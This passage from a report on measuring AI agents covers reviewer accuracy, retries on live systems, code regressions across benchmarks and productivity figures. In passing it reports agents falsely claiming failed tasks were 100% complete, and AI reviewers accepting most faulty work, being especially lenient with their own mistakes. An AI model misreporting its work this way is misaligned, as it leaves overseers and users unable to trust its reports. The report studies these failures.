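Iyengar gives the general formula. If a reviewer accepts right work with probability τ and wrong work with probability *f*, the share of accepted work that is right is

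τ*p*/(τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When τ equals *f*, the two cancel and the formula reduces to *p*. The table applies the formula to four kinds of checking with *p* = 0.6. Its last column gives the chance that the user ends up with correct work after eight attempts, if they pick at random from the attempts the checker accepts.

| Checking | Right work accepted | Wrong work accepted | Share of accepted work that is right | Chance of getting right work |
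|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect proof checker | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Overcautious reviewer | 50% | 0% | 100% | 94.2% |
| Good reviewer | 90% | 10% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Reviewer who can't tell | 50% | 50% | 60% | 59.8% |

Pass@8 is 99.9% in every row because it depends only on whether at least one attempt is correct. The overcautious reviewer rejects half of the correct work, but this matters little when there are eight attempts to choose from. Accepting incorrect work does more harm, and extra attempts don't fix it. With the good reviewer, the chance of getting correct work cannot exceed 93.1%, however many attempts the agent makes.

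The same reviewer is less useful on harder tasks. If only 10% of attempts are right, a reviewer who accepts 90% of right work and 10% of wrong work will accept equal amounts of each, so only half the accepted work is right. Accepting work then does net harm on average if a wrong acceptance does more harm than a right one does good. When 60% of attempts are right, accepting work does net harm only if a wrong acceptance does more than 13.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

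*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this effect in programming, where faulty code sometimes passed human-written tests. When each faulty program that passed carried a penalty, more attempts soon stopped helping and then made the result worse. The agent solved the easy tasks in its first few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to harder tasks, where faulty code was more likely to pass.

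Asking several reviewers may not help if they make the same mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. On another set, the small Llama model eventually produced a right answer to 98% of problems, but its most frequent answer was right only about 43% of the time. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using AI agents for economic theory, similarly warns that when one AI system checks another's argument and finds no flaw, the argument may still be wrong, and the two systems may share the same error.

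Wrong results do further harm when an agent builds on them. *NOVA* (2026) analyses systems that generate candidate discoveries, keep those that pass a check and use them to guide later attempts. If the check keeps letting some wrong results through, they accumulate and can lead the system to generate more. If checking a candidate takes far more resources than generating one, checking also limits how many candidates the system can usefully produce.

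### Retrying on a live system

An agent that acts on a live system can't always try again. In the simulated shop in *τ-bench*, a customer can change or cancel a pending order only once. The evaluators reset the database before each attempt, so an agent that changes the wrong item gets a fresh order next time. A real shop would not reset the order. If every failed attempt uses up the one permitted change, the example agent's chance of success stays at 0.6 instead of rising to 0.999, however many attempts the evaluator allows.

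Li and colleagues likewise give every attempt its own copy of the records, because pass@*k* would be unreliable if one attempt could affect another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that the usual estimates of pass@*k* and pass^*k* are valid only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. Gan and colleagues reset their websites before the evaluation, but still found signs that one run had affected the next in at least one task.

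Some of the failed attempts would also have done damage on a live system. Li and colleagues found that in 10.3% of failures, averaged over 14 models, the main fault was a wrong update, such as changing the wrong record. GPT-5.4 failed in 34.64% of its attempts, and 8.3% of those failures were wrong updates. That is about 0.6 wrong updates over 20 attempts at one task, compared with about 4.5 for the older model o3-pro. Pass@20 would count the task as solved after a single success and subtract nothing for the wrong updates.

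The harm can outweigh a success even if the agent stops as soon as it succeeds. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average before its first success, or 0.67 times if *p* is 0.6. If a success is worth 1 and each failure does *h* units of damage, the expected net effect of trying until the agent succeeds is 1 − 0.67*h*, which is negative when *h* is above 1.5. Pass@*k* stays close to 1 whatever *h* is. For the same reason, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes the cost of failed attempts, recovery and review in the cost of each success.

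Pass^*k* doesn't measure damage either. It counts giving up and refunding the wrong customer as equal failures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes it as a pessimistic bound on what a model can do, and it may be too pessimistic for an agent whose failures are harmless and easy to spot. A company choosing between agents would also need to know how much harm their failures do.

Developers can sometimes make best-moment scores fair by changing how the agent works. A coding agent can write several versions of a change in separate copies of a program, so the rejected versions never reach users. A customer service agent can draft a refund for an employee to approve. If a system saves its state after every action, the user can return to the best saved state, so a running maximum is fair too.

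Someone still has to identify that state, and the agent's own account may be unreliable. In seven of the 102 failed runs in the WebArena-Lite audit, the agent reported that the task was 100% complete. Restoring a saved state also can't undo an email or payment the agent has already sent, so an evaluator should count the harm from those actions even if a later attempt succeeds.

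## How much do coding agents break while completing requests?

Software projects can already detect some of the damage an agent does by running *tests*, which are short programs that run part of the code and check the result. If a test passed before an agent's change and fails after it, the agent has probably broken something. Programmers call this a *regression*.

### Two groups of tests

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, tests whether an agent can write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, that fixes a problem reported in a real open-source project. Each task has two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests already pass and should continue to pass. As Nashid, Ding and colleagues explain in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a patch has to pass both groups, so an agent that fixes a bug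 but breaks another feature gets no credit.

This rule counts a regression only when the agent would otherwise have succeeded. An agent that fails to fix the bug scores zero whether it leaves the program as it was or breaks 300 tests. The share of tasks resolved is therefore censored, like the rewards in *Accelerate Bench*. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) points out that the SWE-bench software already runs the pass-to-pass tests, but the leaderboard rankings don't show how many of them fail.

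Their own paper uses a looser rule, which counts a task as resolved if the fail-to-pass tests pass. The looser rule doesn't change their results, because none of the patches that solved a problem also broke a pass-to-pass test. The choice of rule would matter a great deal with other agents and tasks, as a larger benchmark described below shows.

### What an average hides

Alonso and colleagues gave 100 SWE-bench tasks to a small model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, with three sets of instructions. The first was a default prompt. The second told the model to write tests before writing code. The third also gave it a map showing which tests check which files.

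| | Default | Tests first | Tests first, with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Patches that broke a test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Tests broken | 562 of 9,245 | 799 of 8,040 | 155 of 8,536 |
| Share of tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |

The first two prompts resolved the same number of tasks, so a leaderboard would show no difference between them, but the second broke a much larger share of the tests that had been passing.

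The averages are less informative than they look because a few tasks account for most of the failures. Under the default prompt, two tasks account for 402 of the 562 failures. The model broke all 322 tests in one and all 80 in the other. A single mistake can break every test if it stops the program from loading. Under the tests-first prompt, the model broke every test in five tasks, four of which account for 683 of the 799 failures. In two of those four, the model had submitted no patch under the default prompt, so it could not have broken any tests.

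Without those two tasks, patches from the default prompt broke 160 of 8,843 tests (1.8%). Without those four, patches from the tests-first prompt broke 116 of 7,357 (1.6%). The large difference between the prompts therefore comes from a few patches, and the number of patches that broke something was almost the same for both prompts.

The improvement from the map has the same weakness. The map reduced the number of broken tests by 407, but 390 of those came from the two tasks with 322 and 80 broken tests. With the map, the model broke 12 tests in the first task and submitted no patch in the second. Knowing which tests to run may have helped, but two tasks are weak evidence, and Alonso and colleagues did no significance tests.

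The number of tests a patch breaks is a poor measure of how much a user would care. A patch that breaks one test out of 300 may go into use and cause trouble for months, whereas a program that fails every test is easy to notice and reject. Ignoring the worst patches would still be wrong, since a user would certainly care about a program that no longer starts.

Nashid and colleagues measured regressions with a signed score, the number of failing tests before a repair minus the number after it. They tested four agents running models from 2025 on 404 bugs that each required changes in several places.

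| Agent | Bugs repaired | Average change in tests | Repairs that made things worse | Worst repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 92.8% | +2.17 | 1.7% | −80 |
| Codex | 87.4% | +2.16 | 2.5% | −47 |
| Gemini-cli | 43.1% | −2.10 | 11.3% | −488 |
| Qwen Code | 27.0% | −1.50 | 10.4% | −543 |

Gemini-cli and Qwen Code each repaired over a hundred bugs, but a count of repaired bugs would not show that both left more tests failing than before they started. Gemini-cli repaired many more bugs than Qwen Code, so the count would also rank it higher, even though its average change was worse.

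However, the averages are too noisy to rank these two agents. Without each agent's worst repair, Gemini-cli's average would be about −0.8 and Qwen Code's about −0.1. The results for individual bugs had standard deviations of about 30 and 28 tests, so the gap of 0.6 between the averages has a standard error of about 2. The share of repairs that made things worse is a steadier measure, and it is about the same for both agents.

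Even the signed score hides some losses. If a repair fixes three tests and breaks two, it scores +1 and counts as an improvement. The study also excludes patches that don't compile, meaning the code can't be turned into a working program. Gemini-cli produced 25 of these and Claude Code produced none. Such a patch would break the whole program, although a developer would notice at once.

### When the better agent breaks more

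*TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) gave seven agents 199 tasks on a single program, a compiler for calculations with large arrays of numbers. Most tasks asked for a new feature and told the agent to write tests for it. An agent passed if all the existing tests and all its own tests passed, so each attempt either passed, failed at least one existing test, or failed only its own tests.

| Agent | Passed | Broke existing tests | Failed without breaking existing tests |
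|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 | 129 | 32 | 38 |
| Codex 5.5 | 117 | 47 | 35 |
| Claude 4.6 | 85 | 54 | 60 |
| Codex 5.4 | 77 | 73 | 49 |
| Codex 5.3 | 72 | 56 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 63 | 89 | 47 |
| Qwen3 | 44 | 90 | 65 |

Codex 5.4 passed five more tasks than its predecessor, Codex 5.3, but it also produced 17 more patches that broke existing tests (36.7% of its patches, compared with 28.1% for Codex 5.3). If each passed task adds 1 to an agent's score and each patch that breaks existing tests subtracts *h*, the newer agent scores higher only if *h* is below 5/17, or about 0.29. A user who accepted every patch would probably have been better off with Codex 5.3.

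This is the only reversal in the table. Otherwise, the agents that passed more tasks also broke existing tests less often, and Codex 5.5 improved on both measures. Pass rates are therefore a fair guide to regressions here, but they could still mislead someone choosing between two versions with similar scores.

The figures probably overstate how often the agents would break things in normal use, because they were instructed not to run the tests, though some did anyway. A pass is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because each agent wrote the tests for its own new features. In 19 of Codex 5.5's failures, all the agent's own tests passed but an existing test failed, so all 19 would have counted as successes if only its own tests had been used.

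How often a model breaks things also depends on its *harness*, the software that gives it tools and runs its commands. *WideSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on changes that span several projects, and reported the tests they got passing separately from the tests they broke. On requests for new features, a GPT model with one harness passed 83.6% of the tests that should start passing and broke 2.0% of those that should keep passing. With another harness, it passed nearly as many (80.1%) but broke about six times as many (12.6%).

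An agent can also keep its regression rate low by doing very little. In the same benchmark, a Gemini model passed only 2.6% of the tests for new features and broke 4.9% of the existing ones, which was fewer than several agents that completed most of the work broke. *LoopsBench* (2026) counts each time a test that an agent has made pass later fails. It warns that regression rates reveal little about agents that complete few tasks, because those agents have few results to lose. *LoopsBench* still ranks agents only by the share of tasks they resolve.

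*FeatureArc* (2026) gives agents a series of requests for the same program and measures breakage only in runs where the agent completed every request, so an agent can't improve its score by attempting less. Its "pure regression rate" takes the runs whose final version does everything requested and gives the share that broke something the program could do at the start. A second rate takes the runs in which every request worked when the agent finished it and gives the share in which a requested feature had stopped working by the end. Neither rate includes the damage done in unsuccessful runs.

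### Twenty requests in a row

Most benchmarks start each task from working code that people wrote. In practice, an agent often has to build on its own earlier changes, including any mistakes in them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation.

Cuadron and Gupta turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. Each request corresponds to a change the project's developers made. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote each request from the tests the developers had added, without seeing their code. Cuadron and Gupta kept a chain only if the developers' own changes passed every test in it.

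An agent receives the first request, changes the code and submits it when it decides the work is done. It then receives the next request in a new conversation, with the code as it left it but no memory of writing it. After each submission, a separate computer runs hidden tests for that request and all the earlier ones. The agent never sees the results, and the chain continues even if its work is wrong. If the developers later replaced a feature, the benchmark stops testing for the old version, so an agent isn't penalised for changes it was supposed to make.

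Ten models attempted every chain eight times. The table gives four measures. A chain is complete if the final program passes all the tests. A complete chain is free of failures if the code for every request worked when the agent submitted it and no passing test ever broke. The regression column gives the share of chains in which at least one passing test broke, even if the agent fixed it later. The figures for requests come from the first attempt only.

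| Model | Requests completed | Chains completed | Chains free of failures | Chains with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
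| GPT-6.1 | 74.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

On average, the models completed 51% of the chains. About 40% of chains were free of failures, and in the other completed chains something went wrong but the agent fixed it by the end. Scoring each model by the best of its eight attempts would raise the completion rate to 71%.

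Agents that complete similar amounts of work can differ in how often they break working code. Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash completed nearly the same share of requests and of chains, but Fable 5 broke a passing test in 40.5% of chains and GLM-5.3-Flash in 30.1%. In their first attempts, the two models made new mistakes in almost the same number of requests, 465 and 474. An AI judge classified 39% of Fable 5's failures as breaking something that already worked, compared with 23% of GLM-5.3-Flash's, so a larger share of GLM-5.3-Flash's failures concerned the new work itself. Someone adding features to a program that people already use would have reason to prefer GLM-5.3-Flash.

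That advantage may not carry over to another harness. On a sample of 58 chains, GLM-5.3-Flash's regression rate rose from 26% to between 36% and 62% when it ran in three other harnesses. The comparison didn't include Fable 5, so it doesn't show whether that model's rate would rise too.

### Why 95% of requests becomes half of the chains

The same ten models completed 95% of requests on average when given one request at a time on working code. The 66–84% in the table measures something else.

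An agent completes a request in a chain only if it also passes any tests it was still failing from earlier requests. If an agent makes a mistake in request 5 of 20, never repairs it and does everything else correctly, it fails requests 5 to 20 and completes only 4, or 20%. Counting only new mistakes, the agents failed 8.6% of requests in chains. This is higher than the 5% for single requests, but much lower than a reader might infer from the table.

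Even a small failure rate per request can spoil most long chains. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each request right and the requests are independent, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%. This is close to the 40% of chains that had no failures. Cuadron and Gupta found that in a chain with no failures so far, each new request usually had a 3–6% chance of causing the first one, and this risk hardly changed along the chain.

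The regression rate also depends on the unit counted. The models broke a passing test in about 2.5% of their requests, but 35% of the chains contained such a request. *TensorBench* reports rates per patch, so its 28.1% for Codex 5.3 can't be compared with the 30.1% for GLM-5.3-Flash, which is per chain. The tasks in *TensorBench* are also harder, and its agents were told not to run the tests, so the difference between 2.5% and 28.1% doesn't show that newer agents are ten times as careful.

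In their first attempts at the requests in these chains, the models broke a previously passing test in 1,403 cases. In 1,153 of those cases (82%), the agent's change passed all the tests for the new request, so a benchmark that ran only those tests would have counted it as a success. Alonso and colleagues found no such cases in their experiment, but they tested one small model on fewer than 100 patches per prompt.

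### Why mistakes stay in the code

Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but they mostly tested what they had written, which wasn't always what the request asked for. When an agent's last test run had passed, its work still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, barely below the 8.6% rate for all submissions. In 59% of the requests whose hidden tests failed, the agent had submitted its work after a successful test run.

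The agents mostly broke features they had built themselves. Cuadron and Gupta examined 1,251 failures in which an existing feature stopped passing its tests, and in 1,111 of them the feature came from an earlier request in the same chain. By then the agent no longer had the conversation in which it wrote the feature, and it had never seen the tests. In one case, GPT-5.6 had to extend some functions it had written for request 8. It looked through the project's history to see how other code might depend on them, found that they were only one commit old, and concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It redesigned them, and two of the tests for request 8 then failed.

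Only 14–33% of failing tests ever passed again, depending on the model, and those that did usually recovered within one or two requests. Nothing prompts an agent to look for a mistake it hasn't detected, and the next request is normally about something else.

Mistakes also make later requests harder. After a failure, the models failed the next request about 18 percentage points more often than on working code, not counting tests that were already failing. But some parts of a project are more difficult than others, so hard requests may tend to come one after another. To separate the two causes, Cuadron and Gupta had three models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' correct code.

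| Model | Failure rate after the model's own mistake | Failure rate on the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The broken code therefore seems to cause much of the extra failures. The evidence is weakest for Fable 5, where the difference of about 9 points could be due to chance.

Code written by agents isn't generally harder to build on. When all the earlier requests had passed their tests, the models did almost as well building on their own code as on the developers', with an average difference of 1 percentage point. This comparison only covers projects in which an agent completed a run of requests correctly, so it may leave out the messiest code. It still suggests that undetected mistakes are a much bigger problem than the quality of the agents' code.

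### Can another agent find the mistakes?

A company might ask a second agent to review each change before the first agent continues. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave every model 2,180 finished pieces of work to review, half correct and half wrong. Each wrong piece was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers could run the code and write tests, and almost all of them did.

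The models' verdicts were correct 53% of the time, while a reviewer that accepted everything would have scored 50%. Seven of the models were lenient and accepted 77–95% of the wrong work. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41–58% of the correct work and still accepted 40–55% of the wrong work. They were much more lenient with their own mistakes, accepting 68–82% of them.

The formula for checked work in the previous section shows how little this would help. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted about 92% of the right work and 77% of the wrong work. If 90% of submissions are right, 91.5% of those it accepts will be right. The wrong submissions in the experiment were all mistakes that an agent had missed in its own work, so they are probably harder to spot than most, but they are also the mistakes a reviewer would need to catch.

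### What happens when someone reports a failure

Agents do better when they learn that something is wrong. In another experiment, an agent that failed the hidden tests was told only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair its work before the next request. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain for individual models ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points, and for three of the ten it could have been due to chance.

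The message works because the agent otherwise treats its work as finished. Across the ten models, 8–30% of newly failing tests passed after the next request without the message, and 28–60% passed with it. Starting a new conversation on the same broken code without the message didn't help. When an agent repaired its mistake, it did about as well on the next request as it would have on working code, although the mistakes agents can repair may also be less serious.

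But the messages also raised the share of chains with a regression by 3 to 9 percentage points. A repair is another change to the program and can itself break something. The messages indicate that something is wrong but not what, so the agent may alter code that worked. The completion rate can still rise despite the extra breakage, because completion depends only on the final program.

Out of 100 chains, eight more end with a correct program, but three to nine more go through a period in which something that used to work is broken. Only the gain matters if nobody uses the program until the end, but if customers use every version, some will encounter the new failures, which do not lower the agent's score on a measure of completed chains.

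More specific feedback helps more. For two of the models, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, one message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message. Even after eight rounds of the bare message, over 40% of their mistakes remained.

The person reporting failures doesn't have to be right every time. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct work at random, about 98% of the unnecessary repairs left the work correct. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit.

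### Do failing tests mean real harm?

A failing hidden test is evidence of damage, but some of these tests are unfair. A second AI judge reran the most doubtful failures in the chains and attributed 795 of the 4,787, or about one in six, to unfair tests. These tests required something that the request hadn't mentioned or that contradicted it. The number is rough, since two AI judges that classified an earlier set of failures chose the same label only 55% of the time. Unfair tests affect all the models, so they distort comparisons between models less than they distort the totals.

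The agents in the chains also couldn't see the tests for their earlier requests. In well-run projects, developers normally save the tests for each new feature, so anyone who later breaks the feature finds out when they run them. In a related experiment, Cuadron and Gupta made the earlier tests visible, and the success rate on the next request rose by 4–5 points for the two models they could compare fairly. A project with good tests would probably have fewer regressions than the benchmark suggests. But most of the benchmark's projects are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start, and there are more ways to break something unnoticed in a large program.

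A patch that passes both groups of tests can still do damage. Tests don't show whether code is readable or whether the result is what the user wanted. Alonso and colleagues cite a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which the maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, often because the code was poor or the patch broke something else.

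Tests also don't show how serious a failure is. Alonso and colleagues note that their regression rate gives a failure in a minor helper function the same weight as one in code the whole business depends on. A bug that breaks one test for a payment system could do more harm than one that breaks 300 tests for a feature nobody uses.

Nobody was using these programs, so the regressions harmed no one. In a real project, a developer who runs the tests can reject a bad patch and lose only the time spent checking it, so for that developer the rates in *TensorBench* mostly measure wasted work. The chains are closer to what happens when nobody checks, because the broken code stays in place and the agent builds on it. The harm in practice depends on how many bad changes get past a company's own checks. Some of these show up among the changes the company later has to reverse.

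## What do figures on the value of deployed agents leave out?

A company that gives its programmers AI agents can measure the benefit by how many suggestions the programmers accept, how many changes they add to the program, how many hours they save, how much software they release, or how much customers use it. Suggestions are the easiest to count, but use is closest to what the company wants. Each of these figures can leave out a loss that someone has to deal with later.

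If a programmer accepts ten lines of code from an AI tool and deletes them an hour later, a count of accepted lines still includes them. The count also leaves out the cost of maintaining the lines that stay in the program. In *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?*, an essay on measuring the effects of AI on software development, Shore points out that a feature written in 1,000 lines is normally cheaper to maintain than the same feature in 10,000, and that AI tools tend to write verbose code.

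Much of the extra code also never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as the programmer types, increased the lines of code developers produced by 228%, but commits (bundles of related changes) by only 36% and releases (finished versions of a program) by 10%.

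### Twice as many changes, and more to undo

Programmers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a set of changes that colleagues can review before merging it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

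AI may not account for the whole increase. He et al. compared each developer with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, so there is no sign that the typical change got worse. But He and colleagues estimate that with AI use at its April 2026 level, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reversals. A company that always reverses 2% of its changes, for example, would go from two reversals a month to four if it went from 100 changes to 200. If the average change is as useful as before, the net benefit also doubles and the company is still better off, but the engineers who deal with faulty changes, and any customers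 who run into them, have twice as many to cope with.

A count of merged pull requests also rises when work is undone, because it includes both a faulty change and the one that reverses it. It counts bug fixes as output too. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than pull requests as a whole, and the researchers had no records showing whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

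He and colleagues checked whether developers had to repair their own AI-written changes. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than after merging other changes. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so this may only show that people who use AI heavily are busier. The check would miss repairs made by colleagues or made months later, and neither reversals nor quick repairs capture faults that nobody has noticed. They see no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out a slower one.

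The clearest downside was in reviewing. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier volume, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The table combines the growth in volume with the approximate shares of pull requests that received each kind of review.

| Human review | Before, per 100 pull requests | April 2026, when there were 310 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
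| Reviewed without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that went through without any human review rose about ninefold. AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%. In the previous section's experiment, AI reviewers accepted most of the faulty work from other agents, so automated review may not make up for the loss of human review. None of this affected the company's target, which it had reached.

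Other organisations show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers were making fewer comments per thousand lines of code, though wordier code could partly explain this. People also reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. At the company with the doubling target, He and colleagues found no such gap between AI-written and other pull requests by the same author in the same month, so human review there declined for both kinds.

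Maintenance can later cancel the gains. Shore models a project that adopts AI after three years and doubles both its output and its maintenance costs. The team gets more new work done at first, but the advantage disappears after five months, and from then on the team has less time for new work than it would have had without AI. This is a forecast from assumed costs, so it shows only how quickly an early measurement could become misleading.

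### Hours that may not have been saved

Time saved seems closer to value than a count of changes, but to measure it, the evaluator has to know how long the work would have taken without AI. In a trial that METR (2026) ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

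The trial counted losses as well as gains. If AI saved a developer an hour of typing but added two hours of corrections, the time recorded for the task included both effects. The trial didn't count problems that appeared after the developer had finished. Its result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR thinks developers gained more from AI by early 2026.

A second trial, begun in August 2025, failed to give a reliable estimate of the change. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

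METR believes these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took.

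Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't affect the other five. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds four of the tasks that AI speeds up from a trial, the trial measures a saving of only about 8%. The trial leaves out favourable cases, whereas a positive-only metric leaves out unfavourable ones.

METR also tried a method that required fewer resources. It collected 5,305 transcripts in which seven of its technical staff used the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful work without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the person spent to get a daily savings factor. The estimates for the seven people ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

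Failed work adds zero hours in this calculation, but the time spent on it still counts. Slow work also lowers the result. In the following hypothetical day, an agent does one task quickly, takes too long over another and fails at a third.

| Task | Estimated hours without AI | Hours spent with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 6 | 1 |
| Slow | 1 | 2 |
| Failed | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 |

The savings factor is 7/4 = 1.75. A positive-only metric would have counted just the fast task and given 6.

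The estimate can still count work that someone later undoes. The language model judges each transcript separately, so if the user discards a feature the next day and has the agent rebuild it in a new session, the feature can be counted twice. If the feature would take six hours by hand and each session takes one hour, the estimate could be 12 hours of work done in two, a factor of 6. The user has only one working feature, so the correct factor is 3. The calculation also leaves out the hours colleagues spend reviewing or repairing the code. It may underestimate the user's own time too, because METR counted only ten-minute periods in which the user typed a message, so a long period spent reading the agent's code might add nothing.

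METR calls the savings factors a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity, partly because people often use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Without AI, one staff member would not have made 3.5 of eight sampled pull requests, and those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated hours. Most people also do other work, which lowers their overall gain. Someone who spends four hours coding with a savings factor of 4 and four hours in meetings does 20 hours of work in eight, a factor of 2.5.

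METR surveyed 349 technical workers about this difference between speed and value from February to April 2026. Respondents reported working a median of three times as fast with AI, but producing a median of only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. These are opinions from people who chose to respond, and the 2025 trial shows how inaccurate such opinions can be. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

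Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to merged pull requests from 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced code that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI on 8% of their working days, compared with 2% a year earlier, though the earlier figure comes from only 101 working days. Epoch AI considers these estimates an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

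These estimates include only merged work and leave out time spent on review. They also can't go down when a change turns out to be a mistake. Suppose a contributor merges 20 hours' worth of code and removes it in a second pull request the next day. The total still includes the 20 hours, plus the short time an engineer would need to remove the code. Epoch AI does exclude pull requests whose titles show that they restore reverted code, so the hours for that code aren't counted twice.

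Some estimates try to convert the amount of merged code into useful output. According to Anthropic, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated the resulting gain with a standard economic formula:

*U* = *M*^β

Here *M* is the increase in code, β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and *U* is the increase in their total output. If researchers spent half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

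This assumes that the new code is as useful as the old. In METR's early-2025 trial, the developers who completed both kinds of task wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves an increase of about 4.4 times. Kwa also uses a more detailed model, in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and gets a gain of 1.84 to 2.08 times. His best estimate is about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. None of these models has a term for damage. In all of them, more code means more output, so a change that breaks an experiment raises the estimate just as a useful one does.

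### From finished code to satisfied users

Counting releases excludes code that never becomes part of a finished product. Demirer and colleagues compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work on their own increased commits by an estimated 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50% and releases by 30%.

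The gap between 180% and 30% slightly exaggerates the decline. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that agents working on their own can't release software, so the study gives no effect on releases for them. Without these agents, the increase in commits is 140%, still far above 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, with zero meaning not at all. At 0.25, producing ever more code brings only a limited increase in finished software unless people also get through more of the later work. The decline doesn't mean that AI did damage, because unreleased code neither helps nor hurts users, though it does take up people's time.

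For agents that work alongside a programmer, Demirer and colleagues found a 65% increase in pull requests but only a 20% increase in releases. The doubling of pull requests at the first company may therefore not mean that customers received twice as much software. He and colleagues, who studied that company, had no release records, so they couldn't check. Comparing pull requests with releases is inexact, because a release may contain more features than before, and a company that runs its software online may deliver changes without publishing a numbered release.

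The study by He and colleagues tracked reversals but not the benefit to users. Demirer and colleagues tracked releases and use but could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Combining the two studies doesn't give a net effect, since neither measured the harm done by faults in the released software.

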